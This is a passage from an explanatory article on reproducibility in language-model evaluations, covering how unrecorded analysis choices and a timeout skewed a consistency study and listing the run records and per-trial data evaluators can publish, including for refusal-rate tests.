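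Unrecorded choices in the analysis also affected the results. Some prompts had results from more than one round of testing, and it was reasonable to keep either the round with the larger budget or the earliest one. Switching between these options changed four of the eight rows and moved the share of perfectly consistent results from about 28% to 21%. In another analysis, the documentation described a tolerance as relative, but the code treated it as absolute. Of 98 cases, 80 counted as stable under one reading and 50 under the other.

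An earlier version of the study also called the DeepSeek and Zhipu models inaccessible. Sarkar withdrew that claim after finding that the testing software stopped waiting after 60 seconds and recorded slower answers as connection failures. The timeout most likely caused the failures, but Sarkar couldn't confirm this because the provider had since retired the models.

Of the seven claims and assumptions in the audit, only one, that the last-placed model was the least consistent, remained strongly supported. The study covers one specialised task and one provider, and Sarkar doesn't claim to know how common such failures are. The study doesn't examine refusals, but a graph of refusal rates at four lengths is vulnerable in the same ways. An evaluator can run most of the same checks on saved results without new trials.

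### What to publish

Sarkar could repeat the analysis only because 293 raw outputs had been saved. The provider had withdrawn four of the eight ranked models within ten weeks of the measurements. An evaluator who tests a hosted model should therefore save every output and date every run. Pape and colleagues also recommend recording the provider, the exact model identifier, all request settings and any version information the service returns.

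For a model on the evaluator's own card, the run record should include:

- the exact model file and its hash, with the tokenizer and chat template
- the engine version, launch options and startup log
- the graphics card, driver and operating system
- the configured window, cache types, position scaling and prefix-cache setting
- the decoding settings, thinking mode and output cap, with the calibration results
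- the test items, filler passages and random seed for the run order
- the judge model, its version and its prompt
- the exclusion rules and analysis plan, dated before the first scored run

Verma recommends creating this record before the model starts, since one written afterwards can miss the setting that changed the result. An automatic check can then reject a run if a field is missing or if the model revision is a label such as `main`, which may point to different files later. A complete record lets someone else repeat the test, but it doesn't guarantee identical text, which may also depend on the order and timing of requests and the starting state of the cache.

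The evaluator should also publish one row of data for each trial:

| Group | Fields |
|---|---|
| Item | Item, task, harmful or benign, version of the task |
| Condition | Configured window, filled length, filler passage, position, cache precision |
| Run | Place in the run order, start time, tokens sent, tokens processed, processing time |
| Answer | Tokens generated, stop reason, server status |
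| Result | Outcome label, judge's score, any correction by a person, reason for exclusion |

With these rows, readers can count the items that changed in each direction, try another exclusion rule or regroup the tasks, none of which they could do with a table of average refusal rates. The summary should still give the number of exclusions and truncated answers at every length, because readers can't tell from the rates alone whether each one covers the same items.

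The full text of the answers is harder to release because some answers may contain working instructions for causing harm. An evaluator can publish the labels and a hash of each answer, and give the text only to researchers who need to check the judge. The hashes let those researchers confirm that the text they receive is what the evaluator scored.
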